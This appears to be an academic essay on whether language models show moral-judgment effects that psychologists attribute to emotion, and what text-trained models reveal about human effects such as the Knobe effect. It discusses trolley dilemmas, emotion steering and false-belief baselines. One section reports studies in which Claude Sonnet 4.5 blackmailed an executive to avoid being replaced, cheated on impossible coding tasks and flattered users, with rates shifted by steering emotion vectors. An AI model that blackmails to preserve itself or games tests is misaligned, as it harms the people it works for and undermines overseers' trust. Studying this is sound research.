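Many psychologists think people's moral judgments depend on how a story makes them feel as well as on what someone intended or caused. A language model has no body and may feel nothing. If it still shows a moral effect that psychologists attribute to emotion, either the effect doesn't need emotion, the model has something that plays the same role as emotion, or it produces the same answers in another way.

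### What emotion is supposed to do in people

Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that moral judgments come mainly from quick, automatic, emotional intuitions, and that people reason mostly to justify judgments they have already made. Some visitors to Hauser's website couldn't explain their own answers, which is consistent with this view, although people can also follow an unemotional rule without being able to state it.

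Greene's dual-process theory gives reasoning a larger role. It holds that the thought of pushing a man off a footbridge to save five others triggers an automatic emotional response against it, while slower, controlled reasoning favours saving the five and can override that response. Diverting a trolley provokes less emotion, so more people approve of it. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) notes that psychologists still dispute how separate the two processes are.

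Evidence that emotion influences moral judgments, rather than just accompanying them, comes from patients with brain damage. In 2007, Koenigs, Young and colleagues tested six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes that supports social emotions such as guilt. In the hardest personal dilemmas, the patients were more likely than other people to approve of harming one person to save several. Their answers to impersonal dilemmas were normal. Greene's theory predicts this pattern if the damage weakens the emotional response, but the sample was small, and such damage can affect more than emotion. Approving of the sacrifice also doesn't necessarily reflect concern for the greater number. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) cites work by Kahane and colleagues that links such answers to self-centred and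 even antisocial attitudes.

The evidence is much weaker for incidental disgust, meaning disgust unrelated to the story, such as disgust at a bad smell in the room. Early experiments found that it made people judge others more harshly. Landy and Goodwin reviewed these experiments in 2015 and found a very small average effect, which disappeared when they corrected for unpublished results. Several laboratories later repeated one of the experiments, which used a bitter drink, and did not find the effect. A model that ignored incidental disgust would therefore be no less human-like.

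### Personal and impersonal harm

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, gave 60 of Greene's non-moral, impersonal and personal scenarios to 30 people and to two OpenAI models from 2022, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Each model answered every scenario 30 times. Both people and models approved of the proposed action more often in impersonal dilemmas than in personal ones, with a Cohen's d of 0.69 for people, 2.23 for text-davinci-002 and 12.11 for text-davinci-003. The last figure is probably so large mainly because that model's answers varied so little. Text-davinci-003 was also less willing than people to approve of personal harm, which Garcia and colleagues attribute to training that favours socially accepted answers. They describe their results, published in August 2026, as a snapshot of that generation of models.

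Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, expected models to be especially sensitive to personal, active harm because of their safety training. Such training could produce all of this sensitivity without anything resembling emotion.

Himmelreich tested newer models on the switch and footbridge dilemmas in March 2026. Two of them, o3-mini and o3, are reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. He ran each wording 100 times. The table shows how often each model approved of the action under two wordings. One described the scene and asked "Should I...?", and the other named the dilemma and asked whether the action was morally permissible.

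| Model | Described: divert the trolley | Described: push the person | Permissible: divert the trolley | Permissible: push the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 99% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 71% | 100% | 53% |
| o3 | 94% | 43% | 97% | 9% |

Every model approved of diverting the trolley more often than of pushing the person, as people do, but the gap ranged from 8 to 100 percentage points across models. Among people who responded on Hauser's website, it was 78 points. GPT-4o-mini's gap nearly vanished when the question changed, though this may partly reflect a tendency to answer "yes", since it still answered "yes" on the switch dilemma when Himmelreich reversed what "yes" and "no" meant.

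When two other wordings named the dilemma and asked for advice, GPT-4o mostly refused or gave unclear answers on the switch dilemma. With one of them, its approval rate was 30% on 5 March and 14% nine days later, with the same model version and prompt. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed something around the model, such as a safety filter. A measured gap between personal and impersonal harm can therefore partly reflect software unrelated to the model's judgment.

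Himmelreich's results don't establish that the models have the two processes in Greene's theory, in which deliberation favours saving the five. o3-mini, a reasoning model, often approved of pushing and GPT-4o never did, but o3 approved only 9% of the time when asked whether pushing was permissible, and reasoning models differ from the others in more than their reasoning. The data also don't show how any of the models reached its answers.

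A better test would use the four versions of the footbridge story that Greene's group compared in 2009, which separate personal force from other details. If a model judged all four equally wrong, its judgments would depend on something other than personal force, such as the use of a victim as a means.

Keshmirian and colleagues had six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, rate dilemmas alone and then after discussing them with one or two copies of themselves. Discussion made the models more accepting of personal harm but had no significant effect on impersonal dilemmas. Human groups also become more willing to sacrifice someone, and one proposed explanation is that being with others reduces stress and negative emotion. However, a study that tested possible causes separately found that human groups had become more sensitive to consequences, while the models had become less sensitive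 to moral norms or more impartial between strangers and people they knew. An effect that appears only in emotionally charged dilemmas can therefore have an explanation other than emotion, in models and perhaps in people.

### Adding an emotion to the story

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, tested emotion more directly, by adding it to everyday situations that people had posted on Reddit for others to judge:

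1. They selected 4,678 situations involving contested norms, on which people's opinions are likely to differ.
2. GPT-5.1 chose one positive and one negative emotion for each situation from a list of 12.
3. GPT-5.1 then added each emotion with a set phrase and left the action unchanged. "Completely cutting my teenage daughter from the internet" became "Feeling relief, I completely cut my teenage daughter from the internet", and another version had "sadness" in place of "relief".
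4. Seven models rated all three versions from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

The table shows the average change from the original rating. Four people also rated 100 of the situations.

| Rater | Positive emotion | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 |
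| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Four people | +0.20 | +0.25 |

Saim and Jiang conclude that positive emotions make actions seem more acceptable to models and negative ones less so, and that smaller models are more susceptible. On average, both the positive and negative effects appear in four of the seven models, including GPT-5.1, though its shifts were small.

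Saim and Jiang also report that emotions reversed up to 20% of moral judgments on a different dataset, of 1,008 claims about what someone deserves. The claims come in groups of four, two reasonable and two unreasonable. For example, it is reasonable to expect a boyfriend to take you to dinner on your birthday, but not because you cheated on him. A group counted as reversed if the emotion changed which pair had the higher average rating. By their formula, a group also counts if the emotion produces a tie or corrects a model that originally favoured the unreasonable claims. The 20% is for Llama-3.1-8B with negative emotions, while the rates for GPT-5.1 were 3% and 4%.

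The four people showed no systematic shift, and only one had the pattern that Saim and Jiang found in models. But a sample this small can't rule out a modest effect. If the four were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of a negative emotion would run from about −0.50 to +0.99. That interval excludes a human shift as large as Qwen-3-8B's but not one as large as GPT-5.1's or Llama-3.3-70B's, so the larger models may be no more susceptible than people.

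The prompt may also have encouraged the models to change their ratings. It showed all three versions together and told the models to consider "how much the moral acceptability changes with emotions added", which implies that the emotions should matter. Showing each version in a separate session without that instruction would remove this strong demand characteristic.

### Whose emotion it is

Each added phrase attributes the emotion to the narrator, who is also the person who acted. Saim and Jiang interpret the results with affect-as-information theory, which is about the feelings of whoever is judging. For example, a reader in a bad mood may mistake the mood for a reaction to the story and judge the parent more harshly. In this experiment the model is the reader, and the prompt contains nothing about the reader's mood.

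The reader's mood is irrelevant to whether the parent did wrong, so letting it affect the rating would be a mistake, but the parent's mood is evidence about the parent. Someone who feels joy at cutting off a daughter may be enjoying the control, while someone who feels sad about it may have acted reluctantly. Some phrases come closer to stating a motive. For example, "out of compassion" gives a reason for the action, and compassion raised the models' ratings more than any other positive emotion did.

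Remorse raised the ratings given by most models and all four people, although it is a negative emotion. Saim and Jiang suggest that raters take remorse as a sign that the narrator recognises having done something wrong. This explains the result better than the idea that unpleasant words simply lower ratings. It also makes their study closer to Wu and Dreher's work on whistleblowers' motives than to Haidt's or Greene's claims about what a judge feels. The small models seem to interpret other people's emotions more crudely than people do, mostly treating pleasant feelings as excuses and unpleasant ones as signs of guilt.

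To test the effect of the judge's emotion, a researcher could have the model read an unrelated upsetting passage, such as an account of a car accident, and then rate the original situation with no emotion added. A group of people would need to do the same for comparison. Given past findings on incidental disgust, their ratings might barely change, in which case a large shift in the model's ratings would differ from the human pattern.

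### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Researchers who can see inside a model can look for something like an emotional state of its own. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did this at Anthropic with the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They looked for a direction in the model's internal state for each of 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless":

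1. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each word, about a character who felt that emotion. The instructions banned the word itself and its synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through behaviour, dialogue and circumstances.
2. The researchers ran the stories through the model and averaged its internal state from the 50th token of each story onwards.
3. They subtracted the average for all the emotions from the average for each one.
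4. They removed the main patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral conversations.

The resulting directions, called emotion vectors, respond to meaning as well as wording. In one test, a user feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. When the dose rises from 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000, the "terrified" vector becomes more active, although only one digit has changed and the user sounds happy.

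Steering with the vectors changed the model's choices. The researchers had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and gave each activity a chess-style Elo rating. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Between two otherwise equally preferred activities, the model would choose the steered one about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

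The vectors also affected the model's behaviour. In one scenario, the model manages a company's email and learns that another system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72%, and adding the same amount of "calm" lowered it to 0%. The researchers used an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the test too often to attempt blackmail.

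Other experiments used coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. The model cheated in about 5% of runs when the researchers suppressed the "desperate" vector and about 70% when they strengthened it, sometimes with no sign of desperation in its text. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made the model more likely to go along with users' implausible claims, and suppressing these vectors made it harsher.

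These effects varied with the emotion in ways that simply disrupting the model would not explain. A single scale from pleasant to unpleasant would not explain them either, because both "happy" and "sad" reduced blackmail.

None of the main experiments asked the model to judge a moral vignette. The blackmail and cheating experiments tested what a model does under pressure, which may have little to do with how it judges the chairman. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* ran a closer test, steering models along a direction linked to vivid descriptions of suffering. The steering changed which action the models preferred in moral dilemmas, although strong steering also affected their accuracy on a general test of moral judgment. But that direction came from changes to the victims' situation, so it may represent how much the victims suffer rather than any reaction to their suffering.

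### Do the vectors count as affect?

Sofroniew and colleagues say that the model has "functional emotions", meaning that it behaves somewhat as a person with the emotion would, and that internal representations of the emotion help to cause this. They decline to claim that the model feels anything, and their study doesn't address whether it could. They also list several differences from human emotion:

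- People's emotions involve the body, such as a faster heartbeat or a change in hormones. Some theorists hold that an emotion just *is* the result of such bodily states, in which case a language model can't have one.
- People's emotions last. Someone who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, whereas the vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state but couldn't exclude one. They add that a model may not need one, because it can look back at earlier text whenever it produces a token.
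- People feel their emotions from their own point of view. The model uses the same vectors for the user, for characters in stories and for itself.

A functionalist could reply that an emotion is whatever plays the right causal role, and that the vectors play part of that role. Alarming situations activate the vectors, and the vectors change what the model prefers and does. A critic could answer that the model is only working out how a character would behave, as a novelist does without sharing the character's feelings. Sofroniew and colleagues accept that the vectors probably come from learning to predict characters in text. But they point out that the assistant is also a character the model produces, so whatever drives the character drives the model's behaviour.

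For moral psychology, the most important of these objections is that the vectors aren't tied to a particular person's emotions. In Greene's theory, the person who judges the footbridge story is the one who recoils from it, but a fear vector that is active while a model reads the story might represent the fear of the man on the bridge. Sofroniew and colleagues offer a partial solution. They found that vector activity just before the model's reply predicted the reply's emotional tone better than activity at the end of the user's message did (correlations of 0.87 and 0.59), so measurements taken just before the reply are more likely to reflect the model's own response.

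### Arguing from a model without feelings

Someone who believes that models feel nothing might use them to argue against Haidt and Greene:

1. Language models approve of diverting the trolley more readily than of pushing the man.
2. Language models have no affect, meaning nothing like feeling or emotion.
3. So a system can show this effect without affect.
4. So people don't need affect to show it either.

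The first step holds for the models Himmelreich tested, but their gap may be a different effect that goes in the same direction as the human one. If safety training produces the models' gap, it reveals little about why people object to pushing.

The second step depends on whether emotion vectors count as affect, which is disputed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has internal states that represent emotions and change its behaviour. If these states are affect, the step fails for that model. Otherwise the step can stand, but the conclusion then covers only felt emotion. The effect might still depend on an unfelt representation of horror. That would leave much of Greene's account intact, since his theory requires a quick response that pushes the verdict in one direction.

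Even if the first two steps hold, the third needs a qualification. Saim and Jiang note that models learn from text by people whose own judgments were full of emotion. A model might therefore reproduce a pattern that exists only because people recoiled from certain harms and wrote accordingly. This would be evidence that a system can reproduce the pattern without affect, but not that the pattern could have arisen without it.

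The last step doesn't follow, because people may produce the effect in a different way from models. Koenigs and colleagues' patients are better evidence on this point, since they are people whose judgments changed when damage impaired a brain region involved in emotion. A model's answers can't overturn that result. They could refute the much stronger claim that nothing could show the effect without emotion, but neither Haidt nor Greene needs that claim.

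The argument does allow that someone could learn from others to condemn pushing without feeling horror each time. Emotion might then explain why a community came to hold the norm, but not every individual verdict.

A version of the patient study on a model would be more informative than the argument. Researchers could measure the "horrified" vector just before the model answers the footbridge and switch questions, then suppress it and ask again. If the vector plays the role Greene thinks emotion plays in people, it should be more active for the footbridge than for the switch. Suppressing it should also make the model approve of pushing more often without changing its answers to impersonal dilemmas, as in the patients. If suppressing it changed every answer, the vector would more likely affect the model's general tone. If nothing changed, the model's objection to pushing would not depend on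 that representation, although it could depend on another one.

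## What text-trained models can show about the human effects

Text-trained models can help show how much of an effect seen in people a learner could pick up from language alone. Everyone who answers a question about the chairman has also been hurt, scolded and forgiven, and no experiment can remove those experiences. A base model, by contrast, has learned only from text. Finding the effect in a model without feelings still wouldn't prove that feeling plays no part in people's moral judgments.

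### A baseline made from language

Some psychologists think the ability to understand that others can hold false beliefs is largely innate. Others think children build it partly from language, for example from verbs such as "know" and "think" or from sentences such as "Mary thought that Fred went to the movies". *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022) tested how much of this ability a learner could get from language by giving the same stories to people and to OpenAI's GPT-3. The model served as a distributional baseline, an estimate of how much of a human effect can be learned from the way words are distributed in text. The stories have no moral content, but blame depends on what someone believed, and the method would work for moral effects too.

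In one of the study's 12 stories, Sean puts a book in a box and Anna later moves it to a basket. In some versions Sean watches her move it, and in others he is out of the room. The story ends with an unfinished sentence, either "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the". A reader who keeps track of what Sean knows will finish it with "basket" if he saw the move and "box" if he didn't. Every version mentions each place twice, and the researchers varied which place came first and which came last, so a model couldn't succeed by picking the place mentioned most often or most recently.

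They measured the model's answer with log odds:

L = log p(box) − log p(basket)

If L is above zero, the model assigns "box" a higher probability as the ending. GPT-3 assigned a higher probability to the correct place in 74.5% of the 192 passages. The researchers kept answers from 613 people, who each completed one passage, and 82.7% of them named the correct place.

That gap depends on whom the researchers counted. The 82.7% leaves out 513 of the 1,156 people they recruited, who wrongly answered at least one of two questions about where the object was at the start and at the end. Among everyone who named one of the two places, accuracy was 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's. The researchers had registered the exclusions in advance, and many of the excluded people probably weren't reading, since most of the wrong answers to the two questions named neither place.

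### Does the model account for people's answers?

Two groups can have similar averages for unrelated reasons, so Trott and colleagues also predicted each person's answer from GPT-3's log odds for the same passage. In simplified form, the equation is

log [P(box) / P(basket)] = a + b·L + c·K

P is the probability that a person gives each answer, and K is 1 if Sean missed the move and 0 if he saw it. The full version also includes terms for the passage's wording and order. If people's answers reflected only the language statistics that GPT-3 had learned, L would already account for the effect of Sean's knowledge, and c would be zero. Adding K clearly improved the predictions (χ² = 30.4, p < 0.001), so people responded to what Sean knew in a way that GPT-3's probabilities didn't capture.

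This test can understate the role of language. GPT-3's log odds measure what text contains imperfectly, and if they are noisy, K will improve the predictions even if people rely only on text. The test can also overstate that role, because the main analysis used a version of GPT-3 that had been further trained to follow instructions. When the models completed the sentences freely, this version got 73.4% right and the base version got 60.4%. The side-effect effect is much weaker in base models than in assistants, so a baseline that included post-training could be badly misleading there.

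### Forty-one baselines instead of one

A different model might give a different estimate. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, ran the same 192 passages on 41 open-weight models from five families, about half of them base models. Only 14 of the 41 responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. The best models matched GPT-3's accuracy of 74.5%, and the average was 56.4%. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the number of parameters.

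The effect of the character's knowledge (K) was larger in people than in any of the many models tested. For every model, K also improved predictions of people's answers after accounting for the model's own predictions. Learning from text, at least as these models do it, was therefore not enough to produce the human effect.

The result was different for the wording of the last sentence. Both people and, on average, the 41 models were more likely to name the old, incorrect place after "thinks" than after a phrase such as "looks for". On a log-odds scale, the effect was 1.02 in people, and the median among the models was 1.08. The models' effects ranged from 11.67 to 1.5 in the opposite direction, and almost any human result would fall within a range that wide. The closeness of the models' median to the human effect is better evidence that text could be enough to produce this effect.

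Trott and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference. People often write "John thinks the book is in the box" when they doubt that it is, so a learner could pick up the implied doubt as a convention about the word "thinks". To work out what John knows, a reader has to keep track of who was in the room and when. If that is right, text is a more plausible source for effects that depend on how people use a particular word than for effects that depend on following a story. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about which kind the side-effect effect is.

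The finding about knowledge may not hold for stronger models, since the sample left out the leading commercial systems. But those systems have had extra training, so they would be poor baselines for what can be learned from language alone, even if they matched people perfectly.

### What "not intentionally" suggests

Adams and Steadman give a pragmatic explanation of the side-effect effect, based on what people want to convey. If someone says that the chairman didn't harm the environment intentionally, listeners will probably hear an excuse, even though the sentence doesn't state one. Philosophers call this kind of suggestion an implicature. People who blame the chairman don't want to excuse him, so they say that he acted intentionally, even if their concept of intentional action doesn't cover what he did. In the help version, there is nothing to excuse, so people can say that he didn't help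 intentionally without suggesting anything they want to avoid.

In *Intention, Intentional Action and Moral Considerations*, Knobe accepted that his first experiment couldn't rule this out and looked for a test without the word "intentionally". He relied on the idea that people explain an action by someone's goal only if they think the action was intentional. Nobody would say that a man who fell on his way to the fridge "tripped in order to get a beer". Knobe asked 77 people how right it sounded to say that the chairman harmed, or helped, the environment "in order to increase profits". On a scale from −3 to +3, the average rating was 0.6 for harm and −1 for help.

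This difference is hard to explain by implicature, because saying that a sentence sounds wrong doesn't excuse anyone. However, a rating of 0.6 is close to the middle of the scale. People may also accept "in order to" because the chairman has to allow the harm to get the profit. They could then count the harm as part of his plan whether or not they blame him.

In a second experiment, with about 16 people in each group, Knobe changed only the form of the word:

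| Question about the chairman | Harm: "yes" | Help: "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Did he do it intentionally? | 87% | 20% |
| Was it his intention? | 29% | 0% |

Most people therefore thought that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally but had no intention to harm it. Knobe and Burra describe the same split in *The Folk Concepts of Intention and Intentional Action* and conclude that people apply "intention" according to what they think was in the person's mind, while their use of "intentionally" also depends on whether the behaviour was good or bad.

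Knobe, in *Person as Scientist, Person as Moralist*, defends a conceptual explanation, on which moral considerations are part of our ability to understand one another's minds. On the view he opposes, people understand minds much as a scientist would, and moral judgments only interfere, for instance through implicature. His main evidence is that the effect extends beyond the word "intentionally". People tend to agree that the chairman "decided" to harm the environment and to disagree that he "decided" to help it, and Knobe reports the same pattern for "in favor of" and "advocating". A defender of the pragmatic explanation would have to find a similar implicature for each of these.

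If the pragmatic explanation is right, the effect should disappear when people can condemn the chairman in some other way. *How to cancel the Knobe effect* (Lindauer and Southwood, 2021) reports that it does if the condemnation is strong enough. But participants rated a single statement that denied the harm was intentional and then blamed the chairman, so they may have agreed with it because of the blame. When people rated his blame in one statement and then his intention in another, they still tended to agree that he harmed the environment intentionally. This counts against the pragmatic explanation, although people may understand "intentionally" more narrowly in some sentences than in others.

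### A matching test for side effects

No one seems to have used base models as a distributional baseline for the side-effect effect. Raimondi and colleagues found only a weak effect in base models, but they asked for ratings from 0 to 10, which a base model may produce without using the story. A test like the one for false beliefs would let the model finish a sentence instead:

1. Write several dozen new stories like the one about the beekeeper, each with a harmful and a helpful side effect. Have a new group of people choose the ending of the last sentence, with one story per person.
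2. End the harmful version with "She drove out the bumblebees" and the helpful one with "She brought back the bumblebees". For each, calculate L = log p(intentionally) − log p(unintentionally) for the next word.
3. Subtract to get the gap, G = L(harm) − L(help).
4. Calculate the gap again from the last sentences alone, with the stories removed.
5. Repeat the test with other wordings, such as "in order to get a better price" against "while getting a better price".
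6. Check that the model finds "She knew this would happen" more probable than "She had no idea this would happen".
7. Run all of this on dozens of base models of different sizes, and see where the human gap falls among theirs.

Knobe's original percentages give a human log-odds gap of about 2.7, since log(0.82/0.18) is 1.5 and log(0.23/0.77) is −1.2. The new group's answers would give the human gap for the new stories.

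The fourth step separates the effect of the story from the effect of the wording. Mizumoto's participants found "intentionally improved the environment" odd even without reading a story, and a model might have the same tendency. If G is 2.0 with the story and 1.5 without it, only 0.5 comes from the story.

Knobe's "intention" question would be a useful extra wording to test on models. "Intention" and "intentionally" look alike and probably turn up in similar texts, but the difference between harm and help in people's answers was 67 percentage points for "intentionally" and 29 for "intention". A model that had learned only a loose link between bad deeds and such words would show about the same gap for both.

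| Result in base models | What it would support | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The gap is as large without the story as with it | Word association could be enough to produce the effect | Whether people still rely on it after reading a story |
| A gap with "intentionally" but not with "in order to" | Text could be the source of a convention about one word, as the pragmatic explanation would lead one to expect | Why people show a gap with "in order to" |
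| Gaps of human size with every wording | The whole pattern is learnable from text | Whether the pattern in people comes from implicature or from their concept |
| The models follow the stories, but the human gap is larger than all of theirs | Language accounts for part of the effect at most, and people probably add something | What people add |
| No gap, and the models don't register what the beekeeper knew | Nothing about side effects | Whether a better model would show the effect |

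The last result is a real possibility, since only a third of the 41 models kept track of what a character knew.

Even if a model's gaps were as large as people's, they wouldn't settle Knobe's dispute with Adams and Steadman. Both explanations are about why people use these words as they do, and a model learns only from the resulting use. Researchers could learn more by changing the training text. Trott and colleagues suggest comparing models trained on different kinds of text, such as dialogue and essays. For side effects, a researcher could train one small model on a body of text and another on the same text without the passages in which someone escapes blame by saying that they didn't do something intentionally. If the gap for "intentionally" disappeared in the second model, it would come from those excuses, which would fit the pragmatic explanation. The filter would miss some passages,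 though, and the result would still be about models rather than people.

### Learnable from text and learned from text

If a bad outcome makes people see an action as intentional, they will write accordingly, and a model trained on their writing may show the same effect. The model is likely to show it whatever the cause in people, so finding the effect in a model is weak evidence about that cause.

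Suppose people are equally likely to learn the effect from language or to get it in some other way, and that a strong base model has a 95% chance of showing the effect in the first case and an 80% chance in the second, because the text records the effect anyway. If the model shows the effect, the probability that people learned it from language rises only from 50% to 54%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 20%. These percentages are made up, but a negative result is more informative than a positive one whenever the model would probably show the effect in both cases. This makes Trott and colleagues' negative finding about knowledge more informative than their positive one about "thinks". A negative result is much less informative if the model is too weak to follow the stories, because it would probably fail in both cases.

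The training text also includes the published experiments, so a model could apply what it has read about the side-effect effect even to new stories. The false-belief study has the same weakness. Its stories were new, but psychologists have been publishing that kind of task since 1983. Researchers could avoid this problem for the side-effect effect by training a model only on text written before 2003, when Knobe published the chairman story. Any side-effect effect in that model would have to come from ordinary writing.

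The amount of text matters too. Trott and colleagues cite estimates that children hear between 3 and 11 million words a year, or 30 to 110 million by age ten. GPT-3 was trained on more than 200 billion words, about 1,800 times the higher ten-year total. A child may hear too few words to learn an effect that a model can learn from 200 billion. But children hear words around people and things, which may help them learn more from each sentence.

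Knobe cites an experiment that found the side-effect effect in four-year-olds with a simplified story. By the same estimates, a four-year-old has heard between 12 and 44 million words, few of which can have come from the news reports and court cases that link "intentionally" with wrongdoing in print. Language could still be the source, because parents may well ask "Did you do that on purpose?" more often after a spilled drink than after a kind act. A fair baseline would be a model trained on tens of millions of words of speech to children, although a model trained on so few words might not be able to follow even the simplified story.

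A person and a model can also produce the same behaviour in different ways. Trott and colleagues point out that people could use an innate ability to do what a model has learned to imitate. To find out whether language causes the effect in people, researchers would have to study people who speak different languages. If the effect arises because English speakers use "intentionally" more often for bad deeds than good ones, it should be smaller in a language whose nearest word is used about equally for both. Knobe reports that the effect also appears among Hindi speakers. Without a count of how Hindi speakers use their word, this result could reflect either a psychology they share with English speakers or a similar pattern of word use.
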